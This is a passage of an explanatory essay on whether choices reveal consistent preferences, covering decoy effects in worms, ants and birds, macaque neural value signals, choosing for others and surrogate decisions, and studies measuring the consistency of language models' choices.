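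The same smells produced a decoy effect. Worms preferred isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl by about two to one, but the ratio reversed when the researchers added trimethylthiazole, which only about a tenth of the worms chose. Diacetyl's share rose above half, which violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not increase the share of an existing one.

Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, found that adding a third smell usually didn't affect how worms chose between two others. It did when it affected a neuron that worms use to sense the smell they preferred but not the other one. For example, adding butanone made benzaldehyde less popular compared with pyrazine. Cohen and colleagues think this inconsistency comes from a limitation of the nervous system and serves no purpose. If benzaldehyde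 and butanone together signalled something bad in the wild, we would expect worms to avoid the combination, but a spot with both smells attracted more worms than one with benzaldehyde alone.

Even so, worms have some stable tendencies that a utility function could describe. Of the 243 sets of three substances that Iwanir and colleagues could classify with confidence, only 3 per cent formed a complete cycle. A sense of smell that usually leads a worm to food can still fail with a few combinations, just as a person with good eyesight can fall for an optical illusion.

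### Consistent colonies

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small colonies that have to choose a new nest when the old one breaks. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises experiments in which decoys and large numbers of options misled single ants but not whole colonies. Colonies did better than single ants at a difficult perceptual task, but worse at an easy one.

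An ant colony can choose consistently between nests without any ant comparing them. According to *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, each ant only needs to accept a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keep searching. Ants that accept a nest recruit others to it. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* states that ants differ in how good a nest must be before they accept it, and that the colony moves once enough of them have gathered at one site.

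Suppose ten scouts have standards from 1 to 10, and each accepts any nest that scores at least as high as her standard. Eight scouts accept a nest that scores 8, and six accept one that scores 6, so the better nest gains recruits faster. The difference then grows, because each new recruit can bring more. Adding a third nest that scores 2 doesn't change which scouts accept the other two.

The result looks like a ranking of nests, but no ant needs to have ranked them. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* likewise argues that a colony can compare options without any individual ant comparing them. We can say that the colony prefers the darker nest and use this to predict what it will do, but that doesn't mean any ant has this preference. The colonies' consistency also has limits. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* says only that they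 are immune to decoys "in some situations".

### Hunger and the next meal

A decoy can also affect an animal's choices by changing how hungry it is. Researchers can explain a choice to people, but they have to train animals by letting them try the options repeatedly. This training affects how much the animals eat, so a bird that has practised with a poor third option may arrive at the test hungrier than one that has not. If it then prefers a small meal now to a large one later, the decoy has changed the bird's appetite, and the bird's preferences at each level of hunger may be stable.

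Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik tested this explanation with starlings in 2004. Adding a poor option changed the birds' choices when it also led to a difference in their energy reserves. When the researchers removed that difference, the effect disappeared. Researchers who don't control for hunger therefore can't tell whether an animal's preferences are inconsistent or its hunger has changed. The result doesn't show that hunger causes every decoy effect, and hunger would be a poor explanation of the worms' reaction to diacetyl.

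The successful experiments controlled for changes in hunger. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues stopped recording when a macaque's choices showed that it was getting full, and left out the later trials for 163 of their 694 neurons. Katzen and colleagues let their worms feed for only 12 minutes for the same reason. These sensible precautions mean that the results describe preferences at a fairly constant level of hunger. Over a whole day, the same monkey might well make inconsistent choices, as shoppers do when we combine their purchases from spring and autumn.

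Intransitive choices can even be the best way to get food. Suppose an animal wants as much energy per minute as possible and may find three foods:

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | Rare everywhere |
| B | 5 | 2 | Always available in some places, absent from others |
| C | 7 | 3 | Rare everywhere |

Where B is always available, the animal can count on 2.5 units a minute. If it finds A there, it should eat A, because 3 units in one minute is better than 2.5. If it finds C there, it should ignore C and eat B, because three minutes spent on B would bring in 7.5 units. But if it finds A and C together in a place without B, it may wait a long time for more food, so it should take C, the larger meal. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

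An observer who recorded only the three pairs would call the animal's preferences intransitive. Its aim has stayed the same, but it also uses the available options to judge what it is likely to find next. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows in a more general model that an animal maximizing its rate of food intake can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an option may soon disappear or a better one may soon return. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* describes the animal's problem as whether to spend time on a poor food now or wait for a better one. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer had shown in 2007 that intransitive choices can maximize an animal's fitness (roughly, its expected reproductive success) when its options may be available again later.

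We could explain away any cycle by inventing a suitable environment, so we should test the explanation. In the example, if we make B common in the place where the animal finds A and C, the animal should switch from C to A, even if we never offer B alongside them. If the animal keeps choosing C after it has had time to learn that B is common, the explanation is probably wrong.

Slime moulds, which also fell for a decoy, give better evidence of an aim. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which *Physarum* could reach 11 foods with different ratios of protein to carbohydrate. None had the ratio on which it does best, but it spread itself over several and got close to that ratio overall. *Decision-making without a brain* lists other achievements, including finding a way through mazes and avoiding places it has already explored. A slime mould's growth seems to regulate its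 diet, though we may hesitate to say that it wants a balanced one. We couldn't have learned about this regulation from a decoy test.

### Signals of value

Some neuroscientists think we can conclude more about macaques because we can record activity in their brains. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues recorded from 694 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between bundles of drinks. Some neurons responded about equally to any two bundles on the same indifference curve, even though one had more blackcurrant and the other more grape. These neurons responded more strongly, or in some cases more weakly, to bundles on a higher curve.

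The monkey preferred a balanced bundle to two others, one with more blackcurrant and one with more grape. A neuron that tracked the amount of only one drink should have responded most to the bundle with the most of that drink. The neuron in this example responded most to the balanced bundle, so its activity seems to have combined the two amounts in the same way as the monkey's choices did. Other neurons responded to the drinks separately, but their combined activity also followed the indifference curves.

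Stauffer, Lak and Pastor-Bernier describe similar results for other conditions in *Smarter than humans*. Dopamine signals, which carry information about rewards, follow transitivity. When researchers remove an irrelevant option, a monkey's preference stays the same, and neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex reflect this.

These signals provide stronger evidence than the choices alone for the mentalist view that a preference is an internal state that helps to cause choices. A utility function can summarise choices that come from a head-swinging rule or from the combined behaviour of many ants. In the macaques, signals resembling the function's numbers also appear in the brain when the monkey sees the bundles, and they help predict which one it will take. But a signal could predict a choice without causing it, so changing the signal gives better evidence. In 2020, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory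 reported that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex could bias macaques' choices between juices.

Even a signal that causes choices doesn't show why a monkey values a drink. The monkey may want the taste, the water or the sugar. Researchers can narrow this down by changing one ingredient at a time. *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans* describes monkeys choosing between milkshakes that differed only in fat or sugar. They accepted a milkshake with less fat or sugar only if they got enough extra milkshake, and the extra amount they required measures how much they valued the fat or sugar.

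The signal also doesn't show that the monkey feels anything. Monkeys may well enjoy juice, and reasons to think so include how they behave when they drink it and how similar their brains are to ours. A neuron that fires more for a preferred bundle is consistent with enjoyment, but it would fire the same way if it only helped steer the monkey's hand.

The neural signal can help predict choices in new conditions. In 2021, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz reported that when macaques had drunk their fill of one liquid, their choices shifted towards the other, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed to match. A utility function fitted only to the earlier choices would not have predicted the shift.

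## What do choices made for others reveal about the chooser?

The shoppers, monkeys and worms all chose for themselves. People also choose for one another, as when a daughter decides on treatment for her unconscious father. Her decision may depend on what she would want herself, what she thinks he would want, what she thinks is good for him, or what people expect of a daughter. Even when no one else's needs are involved, people can welcome the same outcome more or less depending on who chose it.

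### The best chair at the party

In his 1997 paper, Sen introduces chooser dependence, in which a person's ranking of the outcomes changes with who makes the choice. His example is a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she takes a plain one when the choice is hers. Her ranking of the two chairs reverses even though the menu of chairs is the same.

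An observer who saw only her choice would conclude that she prefers the plain chair. That would predict where she sits at the next party, but not how she would feel if the host put her in the good chair. Sen offers four explanations of what she does:

- She expects to benefit later from a reputation for being considerate.
- She thinks it would be wrong to take the best chair and leave the others with worse ones, which makes her choice a case of commitment.
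- She wouldn't enjoy the looks she would get, so taking the chair would make her less happy even though it is comfortable.
- She is following a convention about how guests behave, without thinking about her reputation, her comfort or ethics.

Seeing how she chooses at other parties would help to separate these explanations. Among strangers she will never meet again, she has little reason to protect her reputation, though their disapproving looks might still bother her. She wouldn't have to fear those looks if guests chose their seats on a secret form and everyone believed that the host had assigned them. If she still asked for the plain chair, she would probably be acting from duty or convention. If the other guests all wanted to sit on the grass, any duty to them should lapse, but a habit of taking the plain chair might persist.

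Now suppose the host asks her to find a seat for an elderly friend, and she leads him straight to the comfortable chair. Her choice for him is better evidence of which chair she thinks is comfortable than her choice for herself, because modesty no longer stops her from choosing it. But it may also depend on what she knows about his back, or on a rule that older people sit first.

### One dose and two children

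In another of Sen's cases, Dr. Chang has two dying children to treat and one dose of medicine. The medicine has a 91 per cent chance of curing one child and a 90 per cent chance of curing the other. If he wants only to save a life, he should give it to the first child. But he may prefer to toss a coin, because he doesn't want to pick which child goes without.

With a fair coin, the probability that a child survives is 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.905. This is half a percentage point lower than if he treats the first child.

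We can't explain his preference for the coin by supposing that he values the two lives differently. Let a be the utility of the first child's survival and b the utility of the second's, with a utility of 0 if both die. Treating the first child is then worth 0.91a and treating the second is worth 0.90b. The coin toss is worth the average of the two, which can't be higher than both. Under expected utility theory, he can at most be indifferent between all three options, in which case he wouldn't give up anything to use the coin.

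This changes if we include the act of choosing in the description of the outcomes. "The first child lives because I picked her" is then a different outcome from "the first child lives because she won the toss". Suppose he values either child's survival at 1, and picking a child himself lowers the value of the outcome by c, whatever happens afterwards. Treating the first child is then worth 0.91 − c and tossing the coin is worth 0.905, so he prefers the coin if c is more than 0.005.

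The new description also explains why he obeys the coin when it favours the second child. If he cared only about survival, he should ignore the result and treat the first child, who has the better chance, but that would mean choosing between the children himself.

As with other redescriptions, we need to know what bothers him before we can write it down, and the coin toss alone doesn't tell us. He may not want to be the one who picks, or he may think each child should have an equal chance of getting the medicine. We could find out by having a colleague offer to take over. If he just doesn't want to pick, he should be relieved to let her treat the child with the better odds. If he cares about equal chances, he should ask her to toss the coin. Only his reluctance to pick makes his preferences depend on who is choosing, because the demand for equal chances applies to anyone.

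### Soup for a colleague

Priya is ordering lunch for her colleague Omar, who is stuck in a meeting. The canteen has soup and burgers, and she orders him soup. At least four considerations could explain her order, and here each is a reason to choose soup.

| Consideration | Why it favours soup | What would make it favour the burger |
|---|---|---|
| Her own taste | She likes soup better | She likes burgers better |
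| Her belief about his taste | She has seen him order soup | She hears that he loves the burgers |
| Her view of what is good for him | She thinks the soup is healthier | She learns that something in the soup gives him headaches, though he hasn't noticed |
| The norms of her role | The team buys absent colleagues the cheaper dish, which is soup | The burger becomes the cheaper dish |

An observer could change one of these considerations at a time and see whether Priya changes her order. If she does, that consideration matters, but an unchanged order shows much less. Suppose she orders whichever dish most of the four considerations favour. Then no single change will make her order the burger, and the observer might conclude that none of them matters. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to test the considerations in combination. There are 16 combinations, since each consideration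 can favour either dish.

Some of the considerations are also hard to change separately. If Priya hears that Omar loves burgers, she may decide that a burger would be good for him, because he deserves a lunch he enjoys. Her own taste is even harder to change, because an experimenter can't give her a love of burgers. We can compare her with people who already love them, but they may also have different beliefs about Omar, because people who like something often assume that others like it too.

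### Taking options away

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied these considerations in people who could restrict someone else's choices. Their main participants were 303 people in Cologne, whom they call choice architects. Each architect saw menus of three payments and decided which of them a later participant could have. One menu contained these options:

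- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €3 today and €10 in six months
- €5 today and €1 in six months

The architect could remove one or two of the three options, or none. The experimenters tried to rule out motives other than concern for the participant. The architect's pay didn't depend on what she removed. She could send advice, so she didn't have to remove an option just to express an opinion. The participant ranked all three options before learning which were available, so removing one couldn't save him effort or spare him temptation.

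Architects removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the most patient one 5 per cent. When they had removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the participant 65 per cent of the time and worse about a quarter of the time. Ambuehl and colleagues also tested whether architects wanted to protect people from the temptation of immediate cash, by delaying every payment by a week so that no option offered money straight away. Architects restricted the menus at least as much as before, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

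An architect who knows little about a participant may reason from her own case. If she often takes money early and regrets it, she may want to stop others from making the same mistake. Ambuehl and colleagues call this mistakes-projective paternalism, and it would make impatient architects the strictest. Patient architects should be the strictest if they instead hold others to their own ideals, which the researchers call ideals-projective paternalism.

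To find out which was more common, they measured each architect's own patience online, three to six days before the laboratory session. The online choices were of a different kind, so that architects couldn't easily copy their earlier answers in the laboratory. The more patient architects were stricter. Among those who ever removed an option, the most patient let participants take about €1 less today than the least patient did. When architects had to pick a single option for the participant, the difference was €1.59.

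This supports ideals-projection, but the term covers two of the considerations in Priya's case. An architect may think that participants share her values, or that her values are right for them regardless. Either belief would make patient architects stricter.

Ambuehl and colleagues paid choice architects to guess what ten earlier participants had chosen from the full menus. The least patient architects expected participants to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient ones expected. They were all guessing about the same people, so many must have been wrong, and they were wrong in the direction of their own tastes. Part of what looks like an architect's opinion about how other people should live may therefore be a mistaken belief about what those people want.

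In the other result, participants described themselves as patient or impatient, and within each group some were happy about this while others often regretted their decisions. Architects expected a patient person with regrets to take €0.83 less today than an impatient person with regrets. If they had wanted only to give each person what he would have chosen, they would have set a lower limit for the patient one. Instead, they set the limit €0.26 lower for the impatient one. They were also more lenient with impatient people who were happy that way. So they were responding to what each person seemed to want for himself, as well as to what they expected him to do.

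Ambuehl and colleagues also checked whether architects simply enjoyed being in control. They replaced the payment in six months with an immediate payment in an experimental currency, and only the participant knew how many euros it was worth to him. This is probably the most useful control in the experiment, because an architect could still restrict the menu but had no reason to disapprove of the participant's taste for one payment over the other. The share of rounds in which architects both restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful fell from 26 per cent to 12 per cent.

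Thirty-eight per cent of architects never removed anything from the main menus. Their other choices suggest that they still had opinions about what was good for participants. When they had to pick one option, their picks were related to their own patience in much the same way as everyone else's. One wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion." An observer would need to see both the full menus and the single picks to learn that these architects had opinions and also respected participants' freedom.

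### Taking risks for someone else

Individual studies disagree about whether people take more or fewer risks for others than for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney) combined 78 results from 49 studies, with 7,576 participants, and found no overall difference. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) also reviewed this literature, and the average difference in such reviews is very small at most. Most of the research used ordinary volunteers, but *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar) reports much the same for professionals in four experiments.

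Even if people's choices for others match their choices for themselves on average, they may not be applying their own tastes to others. Suppose half of a group is cautious and the other half bold. The average difference between the two sets of choices is zero if everyone chooses for others exactly as she chooses for herself. It is also zero if the cautious people regret being timid and choose boldly for others, while the bold ones regret being reckless and choose cautiously. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of projection. To tell them apart, we have to compare each person's choice for herself with her choice for someone else.

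Differences between situations can also cancel out. Batteux and colleagues found that how people's choices for others differed from their choices for themselves depended on the kind of decision and on whether it involved gains or losses. In medicine, people tend to be more careful with others than with themselves. They are more likely to choose a treatment for someone else to prevent a painful or deadly illness, but also more likely to refuse one that carries a risk of death.

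A possible reason is that people choose for others whatever society values in that situation, which tends to be boldness in romance and caution about physical danger. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues asked some participants what they would decide for themselves, others what they would decide for a friend, and others what they thought the friend would decide. The last question helps separate what people believe about the friend from what they decide for him. Suppose a cyclist never wears a helmet and expects her friend wouldn't either, but still chooses one for him. Her choice reflects neither her own taste nor her belief about his.

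Fear of blame may also affect choices made for others. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes that people choosing for others are especially keen to take sure gains and avoid sure losses, because others will hold them responsible. For example, someone choosing for a friend might take a certain £50 over a coin toss for £100, since nobody can complain about £50. But she might also choose a coin toss between losing £100 and losing nothing over a certain loss of £50, since she would be to blame for the certain loss. An observer could mistake the first choice for a liking for safety and the second for a liking for risk. If the friend never found out who had chosen, the fear of blame should disappear, as the party guest's concern for her reputation would if she chose her chair in secret.

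### What relatives know about a patient

When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a relative to act as a surrogate. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates can do this. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to patients, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports a total of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers.

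Surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference either.

A surrogate may predict a patient's choice correctly without knowing much about the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* describes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered a drug that dissolves blood clots. Surrogates predicted correctly in 96 per cent of cases, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right in 97.5 per cent.

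Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if surrogates agree with patients only as often as expected by chance, given how often each group says yes, and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 for the drug and −0.02 for a question about joining a type of clinical trial, where surrogates' answers were no better than chance. In these scenarios, surrogates seem to have known what most people want but little about how their own relative differed.

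Later work hasn't changed the picture much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement between 33 and 100 per cent across studies, with a median of 71. It includes a 1997 study in which surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who hadn't. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, the clearest effect of such discussions is that surrogates become less likely to say they don't know. So a surrogate's confidence may be a poor guide to how well she knows the patient's wishes.

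All of these studies asked surrogates for predictions, so the answers are evidence of what surrogates believe about the patient. A real decision may also reflect what they want for the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates thought they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Other surrogates reject substituted judgment, the standard of deciding as the patient would. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* asked 26 experienced surrogates about using an algorithm to predict what a patient would want, and five said they wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A surrogate may therefore know the patient's wishes and still decide against them.

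The instructions surrogates receive also matter. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which surrogates predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. A surrogate whose answer changes with the instructions was probably answering a different question before.

Some surrogates may have no clear view of what the patient would want. The same paper mentions a study of dialysis patients in which 60 per cent of surrogates were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing life-sustaining treatment. In a real emergency they would still have to decide, even if they had not finished forming a judgement, which Sen calls decisional inescapability. A surrogate may therefore pick an option without thinking it better than the other. To separate knowledge of the patient from projection,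 researchers could concentrate on pairs in which the surrogate and the patient want different things for themselves. If the surrogate predicts her own wish instead of the patient's, she is probably projecting.

### Same choice, different chooser

Suppose Anna, Katrin and Ute each have to pick one of the Cologne payments for a man called Jonas. All three pick €15 in six months, but they answer three other questions differently.

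| | What she would take | What she expects Jonas to take | What she leaves on his menu if she can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €15 in six months | €15 in six months | All three options |
| Katrin | €15 in six months | €5 today and €1 later | All three options |
| Ute | €5 today and €1 later | €5 today and €1 later | Only €15 in six months |

Anna may be assuming that Jonas is like her. We could tell her that he is impatient and happy to be so. If she then picks the early payment for him, her original choice probably rested on a belief about his taste. Katrin doesn't expect Jonas to share her taste. She seems to think that waiting would be better for him, but that the decision should be his. Ute may want to save Jonas from a mistake she makes herself. We could check this by asking whether she regrets taking money early.

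These interpretations depend on how we ask the questions. We should pay the women for accurate predictions, so that they don't just report what they hope Jonas will do. We should ask what they would take themselves on another day, so that they don't try to make their answers match. We should also tell some choosers to pick what Jonas would pick, and others to pick what is best for him, because otherwise each may interpret the task differently. Jonas shouldn't know who chose for him, because the choosers may otherwise try to avoid his blame.

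Katrin's restraint may come from a belief that Jonas has a right to decide, or just from not wanting to be the person who restricts him. We could ask how she would feel if someone else removed the early payment from his menu. If she would object, she probably cares about his freedom. If she would be pleased, she is more like the guest who wanted the best chair but hoped the host would choose it for her.

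## Do language models choose consistently?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can choose between options by naming one. It never gets hungry or bored, and it can answer each question in a fresh conversation, so no answer depends on an earlier one. Andrews describes an early experiment by Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its average CCEI was above 0.997, higher than people score in similar experiments. But the experiment used few budgets, and a program that spent half of every budget on each good would have scored 1.

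### From answers to numbers

More recent studies mostly ask a model to choose between two options. If it answers the same question ten times, it may not give the same answer each time, so researchers need a kind of utility that allows for variation. One method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It gives each outcome a mean utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which represents how much the utility varies from one occasion to the next. On each occasion, the chooser in effect draws a utility for each outcome and takes the outcome with the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

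P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose x has a mean of 3 and y a mean of 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, so the chooser picks x with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent of the time. If the means differed by 2, it would pick x 98 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the recorded answers.

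The gaps between these numbers carry more information than the gaps in an ordinary utility representation, because they predict how often the chooser takes each option. But they measure how reliably the chooser picks one option over another, not how much she cares about the difference. A person will take £10 over £9 almost every time, which puts the two sums far apart on this scale, even though she may hardly care about the extra pound.

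Language models often favour whichever option comes first, or whichever has a certain label. Researchers therefore ask each question in both orders and combine the answers, so that this habit doesn't look like a preference. Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a horse ten times out of ten when the kayak comes first, but only four times out of ten when it comes second. The combined figure is 70 per cent, which corresponds to a difference in means of about 0.52 if the variances are again 0.5. A model that always answers "A" gets a combined figure of 50 per cent for every pair, so it looks indifferent between the options.

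To test the fitted utilities, researchers set some answers aside, fit the utilities to the rest, and measure the share of the set-aside answers that the utilities predict correctly. This share, called the held-out accuracy, tests more than whether a chooser gives the same answer each time. A chooser that tossed a coin once for each pair and stuck to the result would never change its answers, but utilities fitted to some of those answers would predict the others only half the time.

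### Five hundred states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. After a first round, they concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted means and hadn't come up often.

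Held-out accuracy rose steadily with the size and ability of the model. Larger models also answered more decisively, and their choices contained fewer cycles. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of random sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for a chooser that answers at random. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and don't just repeat scattered biases from their training.

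The held-out accuracy shows that answers to different questions are consistent with each other, which was not guaranteed. But a chooser can do well on these tests with quite coarse opinions. It could sort outcomes into ten equally large grades, from terrible to wonderful, and settle every choice within a grade by a coin toss. Three outcomes could form a cycle only if they all belonged to the same grade, which would happen one time in a hundred, and the coin tosses would then produce a cycle one time in four. So only 0.25 per cent of sets of three would contain a cycle. If we knew the grades, we could predict about 95 per cent of the chooser's choices. Since the list includes both an asteroid disaster and a fall in poverty, some of the consistency probably comes from comparisons that almost anyone would make the same way.

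Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple formula could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and that it did so more accurately in larger models. As with the macaques' neurons, the researchers would have to change this activity to learn whether it helps cause the choices.

### Ten lives for one

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. A rate of ten to one therefore requires a Δb of about 2.3a.

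The same rate of ten to one can describe very different behaviour. With variances of 0.5, a model with this rate would save one Japanese life over one American life 99 per cent of the time if a is 1, but only 59 per cent of the time if a is 0.1. The second model hardly responds to the number of lives, so it takes ten American lives to offset even a slight preference for saving a Japanese one.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" every time when they added a neutral midpoint. They averaged ratings on a scale instead of fitting curves, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the original experiment.

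The two sets of answers don't violate Property alpha, since GPT-4o took the neutral answer when it was available and another answer when it wasn't, but what they mean is less clear. If GPT-4o were indifferent, its forced answers should have split evenly once the order had been reversed. They didn't, so the forced choices reflected some lean. The neutral answer may instead come from a rule against ranking lives by nationality, much as the polite guest doesn't allow himself the last mango. Savage's small bonus could help distinguish indifference from such a rule. We could offer eleven lives in one country against ten in another and keep the neutral answer available. An indifferent chooser should save the eleven, while one that refuses to compare countries might still answer "No preference".

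Khan and colleagues found instability in other tasks too. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. They also had the models judge pairs of cover letters rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to give its reasons before its rating, or to answer as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, changed the ratings considerably.

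Some of these changes are less trivial than they look, since a coach and a manager may reasonably want different things from a letter. Khan and colleagues also accept that preferences may be stable in narrower settings. Their results count most against treating an answer in one format as a general fact about the model. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which removes the effect of position but not the effect of having no neutral answer, if none of the questions has one.

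### The same portfolio twice

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) separately tested whether models are consistent about the content of a choice and whether they ignore things that shouldn't matter. They used twelve models available in June 2026, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, and had them answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Each option was an investment portfolio with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies.

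A language model produces that letter by scoring every possible next piece of text and then drawing one at random, with higher-scoring pieces more likely to be drawn. At the setting Buchanan and Foster used, if A scores 1 point higher than B, A is about 2.7 times as likely. They read these scores directly in the seven models whose inner workings they could inspect. For most tests of the other five, they asked each question many times and counted the answers.

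Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. The models' preferences also rarely formed cycles. When they favoured A over B and B over C, eleven models also favoured A over C at least 95 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

The models did much worse when both letters stood for the same portfolio. A chooser that ignores labels should then pick each letter half the time. The table gives the results for seven of the models, along with their results on a test that added a third portfolio, worse than the other two. A perfect score is 1 in every column.

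| Model | Avoids cycles | Treats identical portfolios alike | Keeps the same odds when a worse portfolio joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

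A model that picked one letter 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent would score 0.6 for identical portfolios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score of zero means that it picked the same letter practically every time. As Buchanan and Foster point out, this doesn't matter to an investor, who gets the same portfolio either way. But position can also decide choices that do matter to her. Buchanan and Foster presented pairs to the seven open models in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14 per cent of pairs in which the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs in which both portfolios had equal value under the model's fitted utility.

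The test for cycles can't detect the effect of position, because Buchanan and Foster removed it before checking for cycles. That makes sense if the aim is to find out how a model ranks portfolios. But if someone lets the model invest her money, position still affects its choices.

### Consistent in two different ways

Buchanan and Foster measure each model's attitude to risk with a single number, β. The fitted utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is μ − β(μ² + σ²), so a higher β means more caution. All twelve models had a positive β, and the most cautious model's β was nearly four times the least cautious model's.

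The researchers then described the same portfolios to the open models in different words. For Gemma 4, β hardly changed. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it was 0.0091 when the question used full sentences and 0.00015 when it used a compact list. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 15, and another has a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. With the full-sentence numbers, the safer portfolio has a utility of 5.4 and the riskier one 2.5. With the compact-list numbers, the utilities are 8.0 and 11.8.

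So the fitted utilities rank these portfolios in opposite orders, though the information is the same. Yet Llama's score for avoiding cycles was 0.994 with full sentences and 1.000 with the list. Each set of choices looks like that of an investor with orderly preferences, but the preferences differ between the two formats. Only the description changed, so this is framing, which Sen distinguished from menu dependence.

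Llama's case also shows that a good score for avoiding cycles may be a poor guide to behaviour. Its internal scores respond so weakly to the numbers that its fitted utilities imply it would take the safer portfolio only 53 per cent of the time with full sentences, and the riskier one 52 per cent of the time with the list. Someone who can read the internal scores can see the order clearly, but someone who saw only a few answers might think the model was choosing at random.

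The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering makes models' choices more consistent. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models often violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but did so less when they reasoned at greater length. Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain themselves before choosing. In all four, an option's position then affected the choice more, even relative to the weight the models gave to expected return, and one model switched from favoring the first position to favoring the second. These models weren't built to reason at length, so the result may not apply to models that are.

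### What pairs leave out

A study that offers only pairs of options can detect cycles, but it can't detect menu dependence no matter how many pairs it includes, because it never offers the same two options with and without a third. With 500 outcomes, there are over 20 million possible menus of three. Choices from pairs determine choices from these menus only if the chooser satisfies conditions that pairs can't test.

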